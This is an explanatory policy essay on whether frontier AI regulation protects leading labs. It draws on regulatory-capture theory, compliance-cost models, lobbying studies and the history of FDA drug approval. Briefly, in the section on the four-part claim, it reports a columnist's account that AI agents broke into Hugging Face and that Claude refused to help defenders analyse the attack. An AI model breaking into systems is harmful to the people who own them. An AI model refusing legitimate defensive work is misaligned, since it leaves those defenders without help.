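# Does Frontier AI Regulation Protect the Leading Labs Instead of Slowing Them?

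## The claim, and the rules it is about

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws, proposed laws and voluntary agreements aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Supporters want it because of what these models might do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, says the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model depend on how carefully developers train and test. Critics answer that the rules burden newcomers more than the companies already ahead, and so protect the leaders without slowing them.

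In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as reported in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Regulatory capture means bending rules or regulators to the interests of the regulated firms. Sacks repeated the charge in September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked American frontier companies to slow down together, partly through regulation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Sacks replied that the two companies set the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. In the same post, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he warned that holding out for their own regulatory framework would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

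### The claim in four parts

In its strongest form, the claim is that safety rules favor the leading labs even if no one acts in bad faith. Obeying a safety rule costs about the same whatever the size of the firm, which makes it a fixed compliance cost. A company with lawyers and a testing staff can pay it and keep training at the same speed, while a company still raising money loses months it can't spare. Investors, researchers and customers notice, and they prefer a firm that is certain to have permission to sell. The leading labs can foresee this, so they ask for the rules.

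*What’s Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026), an opinion column on the conservative site Townhall, makes the popular version of the argument, that OpenAI can employ a building full of lawyers and "three guys in a garage cannot". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes the academic version, that a badly designed restriction on technology brings large benefits to a few firms and small losses to everybody else, so those firms organise and the law comes to favour them.

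Two terms keep the parts distinct. An incumbent is a frontier developer already among the leaders when lawmakers make a rule. An entrant is a company trying to reach the frontier, whether it is new or already large in another business. The claim then comes apart into four statements, any of which could be true while another is false:

1. Compliance costs fall harder on entrants than on incumbents.
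2. The incumbents keep their pace, meaning that their best models gain capability as fast as before.
3. Money, talent and customers move to the incumbents, which gives them a lasting gain in position (entrenchment).
4. The incumbents back the rules for that reason.

Three people in a garage are a poor test of the first statement, because they do not train frontier models and a size threshold (a level of revenue, spending or computation below which a rule does not apply) can exempt them entirely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to Sacks that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". But a threshold does not help a well-funded newcomer once it crosses the line, and that is the company that matters here. Some critics have a much bigger rival in mind. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) names Meta as the competitor most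 exposed to a federal approval process, because of its open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The same column puts Meta's profit last year above $60 billion, so the cost of an audit is not what would hurt it.

The critics disagree about the second statement. In Sacks's account and in the garage argument, the leaders carry on as before. Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) assumes that everyone has to slow down, and that the top companies secure their lead because the rankings stop changing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* takes the same line. If these two articles are right, the rules do slow the leaders, and the complaint is about who wins.

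The third statement can be false even where the first is true, because customers may go to companies other than the incumbents. The garage column gives an example. After OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the defenders tried to use Anthropic's model Claude to analyse the attack. Claude refused, so they turned to a Chinese model. The columnist blames the refusal on the kind of rules Anthropic wants. If that is right, restrictions sent a customer away from an incumbent.

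The fourth statement, about motive, is the hardest to settle. Sacks argues that a company sincerely afraid of its own models would stop. But a company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival that does not, and Amodei gave this as his reason for wanting regulation, which covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A sincere firm and a scheming one would both ask for a common rule. Sacks replies that Anthropic and OpenAI hold a duopoly and, by their own account, a widening lead, so they have no rival to fear. That is hard to reconcile with the Townhall column on Meta, which puts open models only about four months behind the best closed ones. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", but this is only an experienced technology reporter's impression.

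### Four possible outcomes

The first two statements matter most for policy. Whether a rule slows the leaders does not determine whether it burdens entrants.

| | Burdens entrants | Does not burden entrants |
|---|---|---|
| **Slows the leaders** | A town demands a long public hearing for every new shop. The supermarket chain adds branches more slowly, and the newcomer waits to open its first. | A speed limit holds back the fastest cars. A van that never went so fast loses nothing. |
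| **Does not slow the leaders** | A town starts to require a barber's licence and gives one to every barber already at work. They cut hair as before, while a beginner must first pay for a course. | Every restaurant must post its prices in the window. The chain and the newcomer each print a card. |

The critics' original claim is that frontier AI rules protect the leading labs by making it harder for new competitors to enter. A separate charge is that the rules help the leading labs coordinate as a cartel. Supporters of a slower frontier hope the rules will limit how fast any lab can move, and many people on both sides suspect that the rules passed so far mainly require disclosure.

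In the grid, "burden" means a burden that is heavy relative to the firm's budget, so a million-dollar expense could count for a small firm but not for a large one. The grid doesn't cover whether a rule makes anyone safer. The public could still learn something useful from a rule that neither slows nor burdens any firm.

### Kinds of rule, from light to heavy

How much a rule affects the pace of AI development depends a good deal on its kind. Disclosure rules are the lightest. They require a developer to publish how it assesses and handles risk, a requirement Clark compared to the label on food or medicine. Writing a document does not stop a training run, so disclosure can affect pace only indirectly, if the published information alarms customers or legislators. Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, such as a break-in by its own agents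 or the failure of a safeguard. These rules don't interrupt training either, unless a report leads to an order to stop.

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a developer's safety practices. If failing has no consequences, the developer loses only the money and staff time the audit takes. If a failed audit blocks a release, the auditor holds something close to a licensing power. Audits can be expensive. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Anthropic chose that arrangement, so the figure shows what a rich company will spend rather than what an entrant would have to pay to meet a legal minimum.

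Under licensing, a firm needs official permission before it may train, release or sell a model. The effect on the pace of AI development depends on which stage requires the licence. A licence to sell delays products, but while a developer waits for one it can train its next model and use the current one in its own research, so the frontier may advance out of public view. A licence to train affects the pace of development directly, because training cannot begin without it.

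Limits on development are the heaviest kind of rule, and they are meant to slow the leading labs. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes two federal examples. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work in an emergency, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced development until a new agency exists. The critics' charge that regulation protects the leading labs extends to these heavy limits too. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that regulators who try to keep or create bottlenecks in development could artificially increase the industry's concentration and open the way to regulatory capture.

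The claim therefore fits poorly with rules at either end of the scale. Disclosure rules don't slow the leading labs, but they are also cheap to comply with, so they do little to keep entrants out. A ban on certain kinds of training could shut entrants out, but it would affect the leaders first. A rule that would ruin an entrant without hurting an incumbent is easiest to imagine in the middle of the scale, as a demanding audit or a licence to release.

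### Stigler's theory, and two directions of capture

The economic argument behind the charge goes back to a 1971 paper by the Chicago economist George Stigler. *The theory of economic regulation* proposed that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit. Stigler argued that industries with political influence so often want rules from the state rather than cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it, whereas control over entry keeps the gain for existing firms. By 1971, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a new trunk line since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed road carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

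Stigler also described an opposing effect, which the AI critics seldom mention. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they tend to get better terms from the political process. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. A size threshold in an AI law favours small firms in the same way.

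Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in Stigler's article. Later scholars attached it, and several of them have doubts about the theory. Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022) collected some of these doubts in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*. Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, observes there that industries often, and perhaps mostly, resist new regulation and then play a large part in running it. If that is the usual pattern, a leading company that asks for rules is unusual, and capture is one possible explanation.

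The political scientist Daniel Carpenter rejects Stigler's view that the true purpose of a law should be deduced from its effects. In 2004 he showed with a mathematical model that this deduction fails. Even a perfectly neutral regulator will keep deciding in favour of older firms, because it has more data on them and is therefore less uncertain about them, although nobody designed the rule to help them. An auditor who had already tested five models from one AI developer would be in that position. In the same collection, the economist Andrei Shleifer says that a $15 minimum wage would probably benefit chain restaurants by closing their small competitors, but he attributes the policy to ideology and calls capture "not the right theory". So the first three parts of the claim could all be true even if the fourth was false.

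Carpenter and the historian David Moss also distinguish two kinds of capture. In anti-competitive capture, firms get strict rules that hurt their rivals; in corrosive capture, they get weak rules or weak enforcement of good ones. Sacks accuses Anthropic of the first. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on the most capable models, warned of the second, because regulators would need expertise from the companies and the rules might therefore lean towards the industry. Neither kind has to involve corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, and large technology firms have often benefited from existing rules without seeking new barriers. If the leading labs keep their pace under a new law, the law may be protecting them from competition, or it may be too weak to affect any company, including new entrants.

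### The rules in December 2026, and Congress

Most of the binding rules so far are at the lighter end of the scale, and the one US federal agreement is not binding. The table relies on Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) for New York's start date, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) for the EU's code of practice, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) for the White House accord.

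| Rule | Date | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in effect from 2026 | Disclosure duties and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Safety duties for frontier developers |
| Illinois | See the section on state laws | A state law for large developers |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Code of practice published July 10, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; the code sets out how to comply |
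| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary; internal and external auditors assess safety |

The executive branch has also acted without a new statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the restriction was lifted within weeks after informal negotiations.

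Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. Republicans did little while they held both chambers, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, links to President Trump's dismissal of calls for regulation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, from January 2027. That is enough to hold hearings and pass bills through the House, but not to override a veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Any law that Trump opposes would therefore need the votes of a good number of Republicans.

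The Democrats have not settled on a bill either. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Lawmakers also disagree on whether a federal law should override state rules, according to the Associated Press. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict, so a developer could still face stricter rules in California or New York.

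## How a fixed compliance cost can favour the largest firm

Stigler wrote about industries that gain from regulation as a group. The charge against the leading AI labs concerns rules that help one firm in an industry and hurt another. Economists call the general strategy "raising rivals' costs". Under this strategy, a firm gains from a measure that raises its own costs because the measure raises its competitors' costs more.

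Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm cuts its prices until its competitors close and then raises them. Predatory pricing is expensive because the large firm loses money faster than its smaller victim in the short run, and it is profitable only if the victim closes. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can benefit before they close, because rivals with higher costs soon cut their output and the firm can sell more or charge more straight away. Raising rivals' costs may also cost the firm little. Salop and Scheffman's example is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

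Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones, which sell as much as is profitable at the market price. When the small firms' cost of producing one more unit rises, they produce less and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if, at its old level of output, the price rises by more than its average cost does. Suppose a rule adds $3 to the small firms' cost per unit and $1 to the dominant firm's, and the price rises by $2. The dominant firm then earns $1 more on every unit. How far the price rises depends on the customers. If they would stop buying rather than pay more, the price stays the same and the dominant firm bears the extra cost. A free open-weight model that was good enough could have that effect in AI.

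Salop and Scheffman mention the Pennington case, from the American mining industry. In the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis, an industry-wide wage contract raised costs more for small producers, who relied on labour, than for dominant ones, who relied on machines.

The argument about AI regulation is a little different because most of the compliance costs are fixed. A fixed cost doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives a firm that stays in business no reason to cut its output. It helps the leading firm only if it makes a competitor close or keeps one from starting.

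### When the weakest firms leave

In 2009 Congress debated whether to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. The loudest supporter was Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro and the biggest company in the industry. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, which were smaller but still large, fought the bill, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". It passed that year as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act and imposed costly testing, reporting and advertising limits on every cigarette company. The economists Macedoni and Weinberger argue that Philip Morris could absorb these costs far more easily than the sellers of discount brands.

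Their account gives no market shares for the years after the act, so it shows at most what the companies expected from the law. The advertising limits also make it harder to isolate the effect of compliance costs, because they would help a well-known brand even if the paperwork cost nothing.

*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) uses a model to show when a large firm gains from such a law. In the model, many firms of unequal productivity each sell their own variety of a product and must pay a fixed cost to be in the market. A firm's sales profit is what it earns on its sales before paying the fixed cost. The least productive firm still in business has a sales profit equal to the fixed cost, so it breaks even.

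Now the government makes a rule that raises the fixed cost by the same amount for everyone. Every firm's profit falls by that amount, and firms near the break-even point close. Their customers take their money to the firms that are left, in proportion to what those firms already sell. A firm with large sales therefore picks up a lot of extra business, while its extra cost is no greater than anybody else's. It comes out ahead if the added sales profit exceeds the added cost. With the same fixed cost for every firm, the condition is

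φ > φ* × [κ / (κ − σ + 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

where φ is the firm's productivity, φ* is the productivity of the firm that just breaks even, σ measures how readily customers switch between varieties, and κ is lower the more unequal the firms are. The formula works out to something simple. A firm gains if it sells more than the average firm in the market, and loses if it sells less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that σ is 3, κ is 4, and the rule raises the fixed cost from $10 million to $11 million. One firm in eleven then closes, and each survivor's sales grow by about 4.9 percent.

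| Firm | Sales profit before the rule | Profit after fixed cost | Sales profit under the rule | Profit after fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $10.2 million | $0.2 million | $10.7 million if it stayed | Closes |
| Medium | $15.0 million | $5.0 million | $15.7 million | $4.7 million |
| Large | $100.0 million | $90.0 million | $104.9 million | $93.9 million |

The medium firm survives and is still worse off.

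A cost per unit sold, unlike a fixed cost, gives the largest firm no advantage. Suppose a rule adds 5 percent to every firm's cost of making each unit. In the model, every firm raises its price by 5 percent, and customers buy fewer units but spend the same total. Relative prices don't change, so no firm gains customers from another. Sales profits stay the same and no firm closes, so the largest firm has no reason to ask for the rule. Outside the model, buyers can spend their money on something else, so a cost per unit hurts every seller. Macedoni and Weinberger therefore expect even Philip Morris to resist a tax on each pack of cigarettes. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to screen every query, which would cost the most for the company with the most users.

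The critics' claim goes further than the model in two ways. Macedoni and Weinberger leave out any effect of regulation on research and innovation, so their result has no implications for the pace of AI development. And in the model, a higher fixed cost doesn't reduce the number of firms that try to enter, because higher earnings for the firms that survive offset the lower chance of surviving.

The model also assumes many firms, but only a few companies train frontier models. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, analysed markets with few firms and found that a firm can profit from raising every firm's fixed cost, even if its own rises by as much as its rivals' or more. A firm typically can't profit in this way from raising costs that vary with output.

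Suppose three identical firms each have a sales profit of $225 million and a fixed cost of $150 million, which leaves them $75 million each. With two firms in the market, each would have a sales profit of $400 million. With four, each would have $144 million, too little to cover the fixed cost, so no fourth firm enters. These proportions come from the standard Cournot model, in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Suppose one of the three persuades the government to raise the fixed cost to $225 million. With three firms in the market, none would make a profit, so one leaves. The remaining two earn $400 million less $225 million, or $175 million each. The firm that lobbied for the rule has more than doubled its profit, even though it paid the full $75 million increase.

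Writing π(n) for the sales profit of each firm when there are n of them, Hviid and Olczak's sufficient condition is

π(n − 1) − π(n) > π(n) − π(n + 1)

The condition is that a firm's profit rises more when one competitor leaves than it would fall if one entered. Most standard models of competition among a few firms meet this condition.

Hviid and Olczak argue that no firm would push for a higher fixed cost and then go out of business. So even though the three firms are identical, rivals can infer that the one that lobbied means to stay, and one of them leaves the market. This happens only if the increase is large enough. In the plain version of the example, an increase of $20 million would leave all three firms in place, each $20 million poorer.

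### Twenty million dollars, or thirty days

The same reasoning applies to a rule that costs an AI developer $20 million a year to obey. The figures in this example are invented; published estimates for actual laws appear in the discussion of state laws and the EU's rules. For a firm that spends $200 million a year, the rule adds 10% to spending. If that firm has enough cash for a year, the cash runs out about 33 days sooner. For a firm that spends $20 billion a year, the rule adds 0.1%.

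The leader can easily absorb the $20 million cost, but it gains from the rule only if it earns more than that from sales won from rivals the rule drove out. If it keeps half of each additional dollar of sales after the cost of serving the customer, it needs $40 million a year in new sales to break even. That is about 167,000 people paying $20 a month, or 400 businesses paying $100,000 a year. If one rival with sales of $100 million closes, the leader must win more than 40 percent of those sales to come out ahead. If four surviving firms share them equally, each gains $25 million in sales and $12.5 million in profit before the compliance cost, and ends the year $7.5 million worse off.

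If a rule keeps an entrant out of the market, the leader gains no customers from it, but keeps the sales it would have lost and avoids the price cuts it would have had to make. This can be worth much more than the customers a failed company leaves behind. A leader with sales of $20 billion recovers the $20 million if the absence of a competitor lets it keep its prices 0.1% higher without losing customers. Its interest in the rule therefore depends mostly on whether the rule keeps out a company that would have taken its customers or forced it to cut prices.

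Delay can hurt an entrant even when the fee is small. If a review holds up the release of a new model for 30 days, a start-up with 12 months of cash and nothing else to sell must keep paying for staff and computers while it waits. That uses up about 8 percent of its cash, or $16 million if it spends $200 million a year, and leaves it 11 months to find customers or new investors. The leader may well lose more dollars, nearly $500 million in sales if its new model would have brought in another $6 billion a year. But it can keep selling its older models and is in no danger of running out of money.

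The review, like a licence to sell, slows frontier development only if the next training run has to wait for it. Suppose a training run takes six months and the review takes one. If the next run starts as soon as the last one ends, the developer trains seven models in three and a half years, as it would without the review, but customers get each one a month late. If the next run has to wait until the review is over, each cycle takes seven months and the developer trains six models in the same period.

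A licence to sell a model could delay a start-up's training even if the law lets it train without one. If investors want to see the first model sell before they fund the second, a delay in release also delays the next training run. Meanwhile, the leader could keep its pace by funding its next run from existing revenue. The licence would have this effect only if the start-up were close enough to the frontier for the delay to matter and still depended on one release for its next funding round.

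### What companies lobby for

These examples show that a leader could gain from a stricter rule. Lobbying records are partial evidence of whether large firms in fact ask for stricter rules. A 1995 law requires American firms to report their federal lobbying, but they name the subject and often don't say which side they took. Searching the reports for the word "support" doesn't solve this, because a firm can support a measure that opposes regulation. One company, for example, reported its support for a resolution disapproving of an Environmental Protection Agency rule on greenhouse gases.

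For their 2024 draft, Macedoni and Weinberger started with about 2.3 million reports from 1999 to 2020 and kept the 127,850 that dealt with relevant regulation and came from companies with published accounts. They read 3,086 reports, labelled each as supporting stricter rules, opposing them or unclear, and trained a program on these examples to sort the rest. In the revised version of *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) describe using large language models and base their results on over 20,000 reports. They estimate that the sorting is 86 to 87 percent accurate.

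They found that larger firms are more likely to support stricter rules. A firm at the 75th percentile of sales is 12 percentage points more likely to support them than a firm at the 25th percentile with the same amount of capital. The link is stronger in concentrated industries and in those where compliance costs are mainly fixed, as the model predicts.

Macedoni and Weinberger tested three other reasons a large firm might support a rule: to shape its details, to advertise the quality of its products, or to improve its reputation. The link between size and support remained after they controlled for lobbying expenditure, research intensity and ratings of social responsibility. They did not test whether some firms support a rule because they think their product is dangerous, as Anthropic says it does, and a general pattern across industries cannot establish what one company believes.

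The 12-point figure also warrants some caution because the effect was much smaller in the 2024 draft. There, Macedoni and Weinberger estimated that a firm with 2.7 times the sales of another was only about 0.14 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules. At that rate, even a hundredfold difference in sales would add less than one point. The draft's estimate did not hold capital constant, which may explain part of the gap, since large firms tend to own more capital and firms with more capital are more likely to oppose stricter rules.

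How the reports were sorted may also matter. In the draft, the program classed about 97 percent of the reports with a clear position as supporting regulation, compared with under 80 percent of those the two economists had read by hand. The program may have missed opponents, although the hand-read reports covered a narrower set of topics, so the shares need not match. In both versions, support for regulation rises with firm size, but the strength of that link is much less certain. The smaller firms in the data also publish accounts, so the study can't show how a private start-up compares with a leader.

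#### Why AI labs are hard to place

Among firms of the same size, those with more physical capital and more debt tend to oppose stricter rules. Macedoni and Weinberger give the example of a chemical company that has invested billions in specialised equipment and would have to refit it to comply. It can lose more by adapting than it gains from a competitor's exit. In the draft, opposition was weaker among firms that could easily repurpose their equipment. Firms with mainly intangible assets, such as software and know-how, were more likely to support regulation.

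An AI lab resembles both kinds of firm. If it owns data centres worth billions, or has committed to renting them for years, the findings on capital and debt suggest that it has reason to oppose strict rules. But if a rule stops it from training for a month, it can use the same chips to serve customers, and much of its value lies in its models and researchers. A limit on training could still leave part of a data centre idle, which a duty to write reports would not. A lab could therefore support reporting duties to burden its rivals but oppose a training limit to protect its own investment. If it supported a training limit, that would be harder to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs.

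Macedoni and Weinberger also found that business closures rose as rules accumulated, with small firms accounting for all of the increase, and that more heavily regulated industries tended to become more concentrated. They note that this doesn't prove that regulation caused the closures.

### Why the middle may pay most

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang used data on what employees do to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill that goes to compliance work. The share rises with firm size at first and then falls. In firms with around 500 employees, it is about 47 percent greater than in the smallest firms and 18 percent greater than in the largest, so the share in the largest firms is still about 25 percent greater than in the smallest. If compliance costs were purely fixed, the smallest firms would always bear the heaviest burden for their size.

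*Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, in The Regulatory Review, describes a version of the study written with a third author, Michael Simkovic, and explains this shape. Small firms spend less because many rules exempt them, and differences in legal requirements account for 97 percent of the gap between small and medium-sized firms. Above medium size, the cost per employee falls because of fixed costs, since a large company can run one compliance department for all its operations. The study found little evidence that regulators go easy on small firms, which was another possible explanation.

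A well-funded newcomer that has just crossed an AI law's size threshold could belong to this middle group. It might have several hundred employees and face the full set of duties, but have less revenue than the leader to spread the compliance costs over.

The extra burden is modest, however. Trebbi and Zhang's working paper (2022) puts the average cost of compliance from 2002 to 2014 at 1.34 percent of the wage bill. If a large firm spends 1.34 percent, a medium-sized firm whose share is 18 percent higher spends about 1.6 percent. A difference of a quarter of one percent of wages will not drive many companies out of business. These figures count labour but not the sales a firm loses while it waits for permission, so they do not measure what a licence would cost. They also cover the whole American economy, where few firms face anything like the review of a frontier model.

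### Computing costs as the real barrier

The main objection to this argument is that the price of computing already keeps most companies away from the frontier, and compliance adds almost nothing to it. If reaching the frontier takes $10 billion a year, a rule that costs $20 million adds 0.2 percent. Investors who will put $10 billion into an uncertain project will not refuse because it costs $10.02 billion. The firm in the earlier example, for which $20 million was a tenth of the budget, could not afford to compete at this level even without the rule. On this view, any concentration among frontier developers (measurements are in the section on entry and speed) comes from the cost of chips and electricity, and would be much the same without the rules.

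In Macedoni and Weinberger's model, large firms gain more from strict rules where fixed costs are already high. Critics can use this result as a reply only if regulation multiplies a firm's existing fixed cost, as the model assumes, for example by adding 10 percent to it. An audit fee or a compliance officer's salary doesn't rise because a training run needs more computers. The objection is right about costs of that kind, because they can drive a firm out of the market only if it was already within a few million dollars of leaving.

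Size offers less protection against delay than against a fixed fee, because the cost of waiting grows with a company's spending on computing. A company that pays $10 billion a year for computers and has to leave them idle for 30 days loses about $820 million, roughly forty times the $20 million fee. A leader with twice as many computers would lose twice as much if they all stood idle, but it can use many of them to serve its existing customers. An entrant without customers has to find other work for its computers, rent them out if its contracts allow, or pay for them while they sit idle.

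## Approval of medicines and medical devices

American drug law is the closest precedent for licensing AI models. Since 1938, a company has needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. At first the agency judged only safety, and a company could start selling if the agency did not object within a fixed number of days. In 1959 a Senate antitrust subcommittee under Senator Kefauver opened hearings on complaints that companies were selling new drugs of doubtful value at high prices. The hearings might not have led to a law without thalidomide, a drug that caused deformities in babies in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the 1938 law, but alarm over the drug helped Kefauver's bill pass Congress in 1962.

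The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and removed the FDA's deadline. Companies also had to submit their plans to the FDA before testing a drug on people, and the agency could change or stop a trial. They therefore needed both a licence to sell a drug and something close to a licence to develop one.

### How far the law slowed new drugs

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 chemically new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) attributes the whole fall to the 1962 drug amendments.

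He reached this conclusion by forecasting what would have happened without them. He assumed that companies want more drugs on the market when sales of prescriptions and spending on doctors have been growing. He estimated that each year they close about two-thirds of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. Fitted to data from 1948 to 1962, the model explained 80 percent of the variation in new drugs. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, some 25 more than companies introduced.

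The forecast rests on only fifteen years of data, and the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law. Peltzman's model attributes that drop to market conditions and predicts a recovery, so his result depends on whether a recovery would have come without the law. He found some support in a comparison with Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971.

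Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman blamed the law for the entire shortfall and left out anything else that might have made drugs harder to develop. Companies might have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Better methods of detecting harm might have made testing more expensive even without new rules. Thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious. Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee that this caution alone would have cut the number of new drugs even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". The FDA at one point suggested that only unimportant drugs had disappeared, but sales figures don't support this. New drugs' share of total drug sales fell from 20.0 percent for those introduced in 1957–61 to 5.5 percent for those introduced in 1967–71.

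Grabowski and his colleagues used Britain as a control to separate these causes. British companies faced the same science and the same scare, but Britain did not require proof that a drug worked until 1971. They measured how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research spending about five years earlier. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, this measure fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain.

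In a fuller analysis, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the tighter rules multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for over a third of the total increase. They chose assumptions that would understate the effect. For example, they treated all of the British decline as unrelated to regulation, although Britain had begun its own safety reviews in 1963 and many British companies also developed drugs for the American market. One weakness is that they had British figures for only two years before the law. Their result still suggests that Peltzman's "all" is too strong, but that approval slowed the industry considerably.

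### What happened to large and small companies

The number of companies introducing new drugs fell along with the number of new drugs. The figures below come from Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*. "Early sales" are a new drug's sales in its first three full years.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies introducing at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
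| Early sales of new drugs | $1,220 million | $739 million | $727 million |
| Four largest companies' share of those early sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The largest companies seem to have recovered from the slowdown, while the others did not. Early sales of the four largest companies' new drugs (the third row multiplied by the fourth) fell from about $293 million to $185 million after the law, then rose to $354 million. Early sales of other companies' new drugs fell from about $927 million to $373 million over the whole period. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the four largest companies may not be the same in each period.

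By 1971 this had not increased their share of the whole market. New drugs made up such a small part of sales that any change in who developed them would have taken years to affect overall market shares.

In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Thomas (1990) compared companies by research spending, again using British trends as a control. He found that FDA rules devastated the research productivity of smaller American companies. The largest ones suffered only moderate declines, and they gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost in research. This is the best evidence in the drug literature for the critics of AI regulation, but approval still slowed the largest companies, and each new drug cost them more to develop.

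Part of the advantage came from fixed costs. A company must pay for the same trials whether a drug has a thousand patients or a million, so it will favor drugs with larger markets. Peltzman noticed that after 1962 companies aimed their important new drugs at larger groups of patients. The average submarket that such drugs entered made up 3.49 percent of all prescriptions, compared with 1.82 percent before.

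Large companies could also sell abroad while they waited for the FDA. In 1960–62, two-thirds of the American discoveries that reached Britain had gone on sale in the United States first. By 1972–74, about two-thirds had reached Britain first or had not reached the American market. Grabowski and Vernon argue that foreign sales gave multinational companies income and experience during the American review. A small company could license its drug to a foreign partner, but would lose part of the gain. If only the United States required a licence to sell, an AI developer with foreign customers could also sell abroad while it waited for approval.

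### Advantages without capture

The largest drug companies' gains do not prove that they arranged the law. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, built the model of a neutral regulator that came up earlier in connection with Stigler. In the model, the regulator watches test results arrive and has to decide when to stop testing and approve. It sees harm accumulate as

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

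where μ is the product's true danger, t is time, z(t) is random and σ is the size of the random part. Waiting makes it easier to tell danger from bad luck. But patients complain about delay, and an approval is hard to take back if the product turns out to be harmful. The regulator therefore approves once the benefit of approving exceeds the expected damage to its reputation plus the value of learning more.

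The regulator has less left to learn about a familiar company, so it finishes that company's reviews sooner, even if the company's safety record is below average. Carpenter cites work by Mary Olson that fits this prediction. Among drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, those from companies with more employees and more applications had shorter reviews.

The first product for a disease also has an advantage in how quickly it is approved. Suppose a disease has 100,000 patients and every drug for it cures 40 percent of those who take it. The first drug cures 40,000 people. The second can cure 24,000 of the 60,000 who remain, and the third 14,400. Fewer patients press for each new approval, so each one takes longer, even though the regulator is not biased against the later companies. The advantage can disappear if a later drug is much better, for example if it cures 90 percent of patients and the first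 cured 10 percent.

This part of the model fits AI less well. A cured patient stops asking for drugs, but a business that already uses one AI model may want the next one just as much. For AI, familiarity would matter more than falling demand.

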